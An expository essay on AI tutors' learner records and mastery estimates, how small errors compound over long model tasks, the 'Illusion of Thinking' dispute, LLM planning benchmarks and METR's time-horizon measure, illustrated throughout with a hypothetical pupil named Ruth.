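IntelliCode raises a mastery score after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one, adjusting for the difficulty of the problem, hints and slow work. It schedules reviews with a rule named SM-2, the first after 1 day and the second after 6. Each later gap is the previous gap multiplied by an ease factor, which starts at 2.5, so a student who keeps solving the reviews without hints waits about 15 days and then 38. If she needs hints, the factor falls to 2.36 and the gaps grow more slowly. The target mix for her practice is 40 per cent reviews that are due, 50 per cent skills scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and 10 per cent skills scored below 0.3.

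David and Ghosh also used simulated students. Across ten simulated courses of learning, mastery rose by an average of 5 per cent. The students solved 89.1 per cent of the tasks on which they asked for hints, compared with 52.4 per cent of tasks overall. That difference is hard to interpret because the hints weren't randomly assigned. David and Ghosh say that the simulations test whether the system responds coherently and can't replace studies of people.

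*Learning from Long-Term Engagement* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a tutor that summarises each session. When LEAP later searches the summaries, it multiplies each one's relevance score by e^(−*d*/*τ*), where *d* is the summary's age in days. TASA's curve lowers the estimate of what a student knows, while LEAP's makes old records harder to find. This could be a problem for Ruth, whose misconception about adding fractions returns in session 20, 37 days after session 4. If *τ* is 30 days, the summary of session 4 keeps only 29 per cent of its relevance score, although it is the one the tutor needs.

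Dong and colleagues tested LEAP on programming courses. The code submissions came from real students, but GPT-4o wrote the tutoring conversations around them. The tests covered a student's second to fourth sessions. They measured how closely LEAP's guidance matched those conversations and how a language model rated the guidance, but not whether students learned. Four sessions is also a short history compared with Ruth's 36.

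### Keeping the lesson plan

A tutor with an accurate estimate for every skill still has to decide what to teach and in what order. LEAP plans only its next move in a conversation, choosing from four kinds of help, such as introducing an idea or summarising one. A small, fast model makes the choice, but if its first and second choices are nearly tied, the software simulates how the conversation might continue after each option before it decides.

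Other tutors plan further ahead. Adak and colleagues describe one that selects its next intention from a graph at every turn, and another that breaks a problem into a tree of smaller questions. ScaffoldLM keeps a stepwise plan from turn to turn, and a memory that it updates by assessing the student. Ruth's plan might go from equal ratios to scaling a recipe and then to percentages. After each step, the tutor would assess her, record the result and use it to decide whether to go on. If she could scale a recipe from two people to four but not from four to six, the tutor would stay on that step.

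A plan doesn't guarantee better learning. Another tutor in Adak and colleagues' review has two agents work through a script that people can edit. The tutor held learners' attention better than reading did, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

The plan and the learner record also have to agree. Suppose the tutor schedules percentages for week 10 because Ruth appears able to convert mixed numbers. If it stores that reason with the lesson, it can use her mistakes in session 22 to find the part of the plan that needs to change. With only "week 10: percentages" stored, it would have to work out the connection again and might miss it.

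### When the record is wrong

If the record lists a skill as unmastered when Ruth knows it, she gets more problems on it, solves them, and the estimate rises. She has lost perhaps half a lesson. A false "mastered" mark is worse because the tutor sets no more problems on the skill, so Ruth gives no wrong answers to bring the estimate down.

IntelliCode's tutor picks new practice from two ranges of skill scores. A skill wrongly scored at 0.9 is above both, so the tutor brings it back only for review. In a later lesson, Ruth might fail to find 20 per cent of 2¾ kilograms, and the tutor would explain percentages again because its record doesn't show that she has trouble with mixed numbers.

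A learner record can easily show that a child knows a skill when she doesn't. With the numbers in Ruth's example, three right answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.98. If the guess rate really is 20 per cent, a child who doesn't know the skill has a 0.8 per cent chance of guessing all three. If the worksheet makes guessing easier than the developers assumed, and she is right half the time, the chance is 12.5 per cent. In a class of thirty such children, three or four would be wrongly marked as knowing the skill after their first three answers.

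Corbett and Anderson saw signs that the tutor's estimates were too high for some of their 25 students. All of them practised until the estimate for every skill had reached at least 0.95, so if the estimates were right, the number of exercises each student needed shouldn't have been related to their score on the quiz afterwards. But students who needed more exercises did worse, with a correlation of −0.44. One likely reason is that the tutor used the same four numbers for everybody, which would make it overestimate the slower learners and stop their practice too soon. By 2000, Corbett and colleagues were adjusting the numbers for each student.

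Corbett and Anderson also suspected that some students had got through the exercises using a rule other than the one the tutor was tracking. For example, beginners could handle simple lists with everyday knowledge of lists, then struggle with lists inside other lists. More varied problems might fix that, but better numbers won't. The quiz also used a different programming environment, and some students may have studied harder for it, so false marks may not explain all of the correlation.

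The tutor needs to keep the evidence behind its estimates, because it can't repair a wrong entry from the latest estimate alone. Suppose Ruth's second answer in session 9 was right but the tutor marked it wrong. Her estimate would go to 0.30 instead of 0.92. If the tutor has kept her answers, it can correct the mark and recalculate everything after it.

Someone also has to notice the error. Corbett's tutors display a Skill Meter, with a shaded bar for each skill estimate and a tick beside each skill the student has mastered. IntelliCode lets learners see how their mastery has changed and which reviews are coming. Ruth could look at the tick beside mixed numbers and object that she can't do them any more. The tutor should probably respond by setting her a few conversions, because a child's opinion of what she knows is useful evidence but often mistaken. Ding and colleagues describe a medical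 system that handles a similar conflict well. It stores what patients report separately from their official records and flags any disagreement, so a patient's latest statement can't silently replace the record.

Erasing something is harder than correcting it. To erase session 22, the tutor would have to recalculate the mastery estimate, the review dates and perhaps the lesson plan as if the session had never happened. It would then lose its best evidence that Ruth has forgotten mixed numbers, and might mark them as mastered again. LEAP deletes summaries automatically after a set time, such as 180 days. That wouldn't affect a twelve-week course, but over a full school year the tutor would lose its notes on misconceptions from the autumn.

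Researchers have hardly begun to test any of this. In their survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found no education benchmark that measures whether a tutor can detect and undo a false mastery update. They also found no rules for who may read, amend or erase a learner's record, of the kind that FERPA, the American student-records law, sets for schools. Only 27 of the 435 works, across all fields, included a way to return a memory to an earlier state, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

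Ding and colleagues ran their own small test of general memory systems, not tutors, with 15 requirements such as recording a deletion or detecting that someone had withdrawn a permission. A program built to follow their rules met all 15. Three systems that stored the original text met seven each, and a version of Mem0 met three, all with the same small language model. The stored text often contained the relevant event, but the systems had no separate field for a withdrawn permission or an undone action. Ding and colleagues haven't yet tested whether adding such fields would be enough.

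A similar test for tutors wouldn't be hard to build. An experimenter could enter a false "mastered" mark for mixed numbers in week 3, count the lessons until the tutor found the error, and check whether the tutor changed the later lessons that depended on it.

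## Whether small errors build up over long tasks

LeCun's formula gives the chance that a model finishes a task of a given length without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to ask how long a task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete without error at a success rate *s* is

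*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

They call *H* the horizon length and usually set *s* at 50 per cent.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

On a test of single questions, a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks small, so progress can seem to be slowing even as models become able to finish much longer tasks.

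Like LeCun, the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models don't recover from errors. Sinha and colleagues used it only as an illustration, then measured whether accuracy stays constant.

### Keeping a running total

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

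The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about one turn in 22 wrong from the start to do that badly.

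So accuracy was probably falling during the task. To check, the researchers scored each turn separately, counting an addition as correct even if the previous total was wrong. This score fell as well.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

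Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added more errors to it. Greater size had largely solved the problem of length, but not self-conditioning. Self-conditioning probably happens because a model continues the kind of text it has been given, as LeCun's supporter argued with the chess commentary.

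The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them away from continuing the pattern and toward getting the answer right. The software also removed their old reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. But the score gives credit for adding correctly to a wrong total, so it doesn't show that the models corrected earlier errors. A tutor could likewise mark Ruth's latest answer correctly but add it to a tally that has been wrong since week 3.

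Other remedies worked less well or in fewer cases. Telling Gemma 3 models to recheck the total on every turn raised accuracy at first, but the extra text soon used up the context window. Showing a model only the last few turns helped a lot, because the task requires only the latest total. Ruth's tutor can't just do the same, because session 20 makes sense only in light of session 4.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written working, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Gemini one in 540. These models are all from 2025 and have since been superseded.

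### Mistakes that steer and mistakes that stay

Later studies suggest that reasoning gives less protection on other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes models that repeat errors from a failed attempt in their context, even after recognising that the attempt was wrong. In the running sum, a model can ignore its old answers and think about the new word, but a model retrying a problem has more reason to read its first attempt.

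*Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If the mistakes had no effect, the same problems should be easy for a model both times. With two earlier wrong answers in the context, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. The correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, but they suggest that earlier mistakes can hurt a model's performance even on problems where it is confident.

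A single mistake can also carry through later steps even if the model makes no new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger one record at a time and number each line. Over 20 runs of 400 lines, it made no numbering errors. Serval then added 10 to one line number, about 100 lines into each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the last correct number came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two lines.

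The counting was still perfect after the planted error, so nothing in the later lines would have revealed the mistake. A false "mastered" mark in Ruth's record could go unnoticed in the same way while the tutor does everything else correctly. An accurate record kept outside the conversation would serve the same purpose as Serval's reminder.

The reminder has to be short and exact, though. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its arithmetic within each record hardly changed. A list of the record codes it had already seen, meant to help it spot duplicates, also made it lose count in every run. A tutor that adds pages of old notes to each prompt may therefore lose track of something simple, such as how many sessions remain before the exam.

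### What the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute was about

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The paper tested models on puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum is seven moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

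The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles but failed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy dropped to almost zero at around eight disks or soon after. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Most surprisingly, they failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt and the models only had to follow it.

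Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was written largely by the model Claude Opus. It objected that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early to avoid a very long answer. When asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. In Apple's River Crossing puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen found that some of these puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people.

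The second objection was clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles. The first objection, about answer length, explains less of the failure. At about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs only some 2,600 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in that puzzle typically came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

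The best explanation for the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi is that they had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. They could write the method as a program and follow it for dozens of moves, and giving them the plan didn't help. Sinha and colleagues also concluded that the models failed at execution.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then showed that software around a model can repair this kind of failure. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, on 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model contained the method and the current position, and asked for one move. The software threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated the call until one move was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer,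 a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If the system made one call per move at 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would have an even chance of reaching move 693 without a mistake. When an answer must lead by three votes, the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 per cent, and the system made none.

Voting works only if the model is usually right at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested newer models on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces change places, and also gave them the method for solving it. The models were almost always right on most moves, but on a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. It helped to let the model work out the next eight moves before committing to one. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini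 solved the puzzle 76 per cent of the time this way, but never solved it by voting on single moves.

The failures on River Crossing are more likely failures to find a plan than a buildup of small errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and usually went wrong by the fifth. That is too few moves for small slips to add up, especially in a model that could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The two kinds of failure were confused in the dispute because both appeared as falling accuracy on larger puzzles.

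More recent reasoning models still show the collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in performance beyond a certain puzzle size. The models both broke rules and lost track of positions, so we can't tell from the drops alone how much of the failure was in planning and how much was in execution.

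### An error rate that grows with length

If errors were independent, accuracy would fall smoothly as tasks got longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether it does, using three repetitive tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length. They counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

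Accuracy stayed near perfect for a while and then fell off a cliff. The researchers had 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task, and independent errors fitted none of them. A better description was

P(all correct) = exp(−*β*₀ × *N* × *α*ᴺ⁻¹)

where *N* is the length, *β*₀ is the basic error rate and *α* measures how fast that rate grows as the task gets longer. If *α* is 1, errors are independent. The measured values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which sounds close to 1 but isn't once *N* is large. Take an invented *β*₀ of 0.001 and an *α* of 1.03. A string of 50 letters comes out right 81 per cent of the time, one of 100 letters 15 per cent, and one of 150 letters almost never. With a constant error rate, the figures would be 95, 90 and 86 per cent.

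The cliff came at lengths between 7 and 344, far too short to fill a context window. Three other formulas with a similar shape fit about as well, so the data support the existence of a cliff but not this particular equation. Hou and colleagues leave the cliff's cause open. It could be self-conditioning, or tracking position may get harder for a model as the string gets longer.

This makes predictions from the horizon formula risky. A developer who finds a tutor nearly perfect on 20-question worksheets and uses the formula to predict its accuracy on 200 questions could be badly wrong. Splitting the 200 questions into ten requests of 20 would be safer than trusting the calculation.

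### Documents that pass through many edits

The tasks so far have exact answers and don't much resemble a tutor's notes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, came closer with DELEGATE-52, a test of document editing in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They took real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and paired each edit with one that undoes it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges the files in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger.

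Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and then a program specific to the field compared the result with the original. The prompt also contained related documents that the model didn't need.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

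Sixteen months of progress separate GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and newer models may well score higher. But the best models of spring 2026 still lost about a quarter of a document on average. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

Every edit took place in a fresh session, so a model never saw its earlier conversation. Mistakes still carried over from one session to the next because they remained in the document.

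The losses did not speed up as they did in Hou and colleagues' tasks. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion on every round trip as on the first, its score would have ended at 56 instead of 71.5. In a longer test, its score had dropped to 58.7 after 100 edits and was still falling, but more slowly. One possible reason is that a model first damages the parts it handles badly, leaving the parts it handles well.

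Most round trips did little harm, which the averages don't show. About 80 per cent of the total loss came from the few in which a document lost at least 10 points. Over 20 edits, 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents and 55 per cent of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest more often altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice.

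Giving the models tools to edit files and run code did not help, although Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up that a developer could probably improve. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with the tools. Shorter documents helped a lot. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of 10,000.

### Rewriting Ruth's summary after every session

Suppose Ruth's tutor keeps a written summary of what she knows and rewrites all of it after each of her 36 sessions. Its note about 2/5, first written after session 4, has to survive 15 rewrites to be available in session 20. A note written after session 1 has to survive 35 rewrites to be in the final summary. Nobody has measured how often a tutor's notes survive, so the rates in the first column are assumptions.

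| Assumed chance that a note survives one rewrite | Session 4 note still there in session 20 | Session 1 note in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 86% | 70% |
| 98% | 74% | 49% |
| 95% | 46% | 17% |

GPT-5.4's score on 1,000-token documents implies an average loss of about 0.45 per cent per edit. If Ruth's summary were that long and lost content at that rate, about 85 per cent would survive 35 rewrites. This is only a rough estimate. Splitting and merging a ledger is harder than adding a line about today's lesson, but a tutor also has to decide what to leave out as the summary fills up, which DELEGATE-52 doesn't test.

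The losses would probably not be spread evenly either. An average survival rate of 99 per cent could mean that every note has a 1 per cent chance of being lost at each rewrite, or that one rewrite in 20 loses a fifth of the notes. In the second case, the chance of at least one bad rewrite in 35 is 83 per cent, and a bad rewrite might remove the notes on 2/5 and on mixed numbers together.

A program could compare each new summary with the old one and flag any missing notes. It would be less likely to catch a change from "nine out of ten right" to "has mastered mixed numbers", which is the kind of change stronger models tend to make. If the program missed it, the next rewrite would start from the false statement, with no sign that anything was wrong.

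The tutor can avoid most of this by saving Ruth's answers and writing each summary from those instead of from the previous summary. A mistake in week 3 then affects only the summary written that day. A program can calculate her mastery estimates from the same answers, so the model would have to write only the notes that right and wrong answers can't capture, such as her new exam goal. It could add these one at a time without changing the rest.

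## Whether current models can plan

Accurate notes would show Ruth's tutor where she stands in week 9, but the tutor would still have to decide how to use the eleven sessions left. In 2024, language models were poor at choosing steps even when they had every fact they needed. Kambhampati and colleagues tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems with disguised names, and no model solved more than 26. Newer models do far better on such puzzles, but the puzzles leave out much of what makes lessons hard to plan.

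### Models against planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares seven language models with three classical planners, two of which had won events at the 2023 International Planning Competition. The paper first appeared in November 2025 and has since added newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas of the competition, such as stacking blocks, running a lift, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. They used these 360 new problems to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

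Each model received the rules and the problem in the formal language that planners read, along with two worked examples from other areas and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A checking program accepted a plan only if the rules allowed every action and the plan reached the goal. The planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
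|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total, but the best planner did better in some areas. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich problems, where the best planner solved 31, and did similarly well in another area where the same few actions repeat. It solved only 16 problems about coordinating a team of planetary rovers, against 34 for the best planner, and 15 against 22 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. A box in Sokoban can get stuck for good, and Ruth's course is a little like that, because she can't get back a session spent on the wrong topic.

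GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when random strings replaced familiar words, so those words still helped it a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer, which is hard to explain if all it does is retrieve plans.

Recognising the disguised areas probably explains little of Gemini's high score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, for example by identifying a grid with movable objects as Sokoban, but never recognised the other four. If recognition explained the high score, the disguise should have lowered Gemini's total less in the four areas it recognised. Instead, the total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the areas it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

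Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error, a plan of that length would be valid only 18 per cent of the time. One success doesn't establish an error rate, but no model from 2024 came close to writing a valid plan that long.

The language models also needed far more computing resources than the planners. The planners typically needed a few seconds on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes on specialised chips. On the disguised problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A tutor could use that much computation once a week, but not before every reply.

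Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long. The models can't guarantee that a plan works or that it is the shortest one, and classical planners are still much better at finding shortest plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. A tutor that planned this way for Ruth would go back to equivalent fractions and reteach everything in order. Each lesson would follow properly from the last, but she would run out of sessions before she reached percentages.

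### Agents that commit too early

Other researchers still find that models plan badly when they choose one action at a time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that required following several links through a database of facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The agent could see all the available links, and a correct path always existed. The basic agent scored each possible next link and took the one with the highest score.

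The researchers built traps into some questions by including links that looked best at first but led away from the answer. The basic agent took the trap at the first step 55.6 per cent of the time. After a first mistake, it recovered only 5.4 per cent of the time. Keeping several paths open at once made the agent take the traps more often, 71.9 per cent of the time, because it still ranked the paths by how good each step looked. When the researchers forced the correct first link, all the methods did about equally well.

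The proposed remedy, FLARE, looks up to three steps ahead, has the model judge whole paths, and uses those judgments to choose the next link. It follows only that link before planning again. FLARE cut the rate of first-step traps to 17.8 per cent and raised the recovery rate to 29.7 per cent. On one of the three sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8 to 71.8 per cent.

The title claims more than the experiments support. Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024, and they define reasoning as choosing the highest-scoring next step. A current reasoning model can explore a link in its reasoning, detect a dead end and backtrack before it acts. Their results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, suggest that this ability matters. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 per cent of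 the time, almost as often as FLARE, at 77.8 per cent.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) explain bad starts differently. They suggest that a model begins with what is typical in general because a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to it. As the model adds more of its own text, it settles into an answer that fits the request.

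In one test, two small models had to continue a list of 64 numbers scattered around a hidden average. When that average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B added averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the model continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself. This fits the theory, but at some other averages Llama did worse with its own numbers, and for Qwen-2.5-7B using its own numbers made no significant difference.

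A list of random numbers also has no goal, so this is planning only in the weak sense that the model's internal activity predicts what it will write next. The number lists provide little evidence that a tutor's first plan for a new pupil will be too generic, though it may well be, and a developer could easily check whether a second draft is better.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the evidence on longer work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Sinha and colleagues' horizon length is instead measured in the model's own steps.

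METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

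The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, so a model's chance of success can differ between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

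METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Ruth's 36 sessions count as one long task only to the extent that later lessons depend on earlier ones. A tutor that treats every session as new is doing 36 short tasks, and it can do them all well without noticing that her old misconception has come back.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough shorter and longer tasks, and it had few that the best models failed. The human completion times were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

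Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but doesn't take that figure literally. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 12 hours could really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

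Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal growth in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months.

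### Long software jobs and messier work

Engineers have also used models on real jobs much larger than METR's original tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days. This job would have been far beyond the models of 2024, and it is strong evidence that small errors need not eventually ruin a long piece of work.

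The port is weaker evidence about planning because the old program already divides the work into parts and defines what each part must do. An engineer can also run both versions on the same input to see whether they agree. A port therefore depends heavily on execution and on catching mistakes. Ruth's tutor, by contrast, has no finished version of her course to copy.

Models do less well on work without such a clear standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). A model with a horizon of a working week should complete far more than 46 per cent of these research tasks if they resemble METR's.

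Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, based on the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of model ability and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. Still, the method is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

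Some of METR's new tests depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. Lesson planning is probably closer to this work than to porting a program, because a bad plan can look sensible to the person who reads it.

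### Planning for a learner whose knowledge is hidden

Ruth's tutor can't directly observe what she knows, whereas a Blocksworld planner has the position of every block. The effect of each lesson is also uncertain, and her exam may be the first evidence of whether the plan was good.

METR's typical long task, debugging a complicated system, also involves hidden causes, and each fix reveals a new problem. But unlike a tutor giving Ruth her first lesson on ratio, a programmer can run the program again as often as necessary and undo a change that made things worse.

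Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. It has the following parts:

| Part | In Ruth's course |
|---|---|
| State, *s* | Which skills she knows |
| Action, *a* | A lesson to teach or a question to ask |
| Effect, P(*s*′ given *s*, *a*) | The chance that a lesson changes what she knows |
| Observation, *o* | Her answer |
| Reliability, P(*o* given *s*′, *a*) | The chance of that answer, allowing for slips and guesses |
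| Reward | Her marks in the exam |

Since the tutor can't see the state, it has to plan from a belief *b*, which gives a probability to every possible state. After each action and answer, it updates the belief:

new *b*(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* given *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ given *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum gives the predicted effect of the lesson, and the first factor corrects that prediction using her answer. Knowledge tracing makes the same kind of update for one skill at a time. The planning problem also includes choosing an action, and it allows one skill to affect how easily she learns another.

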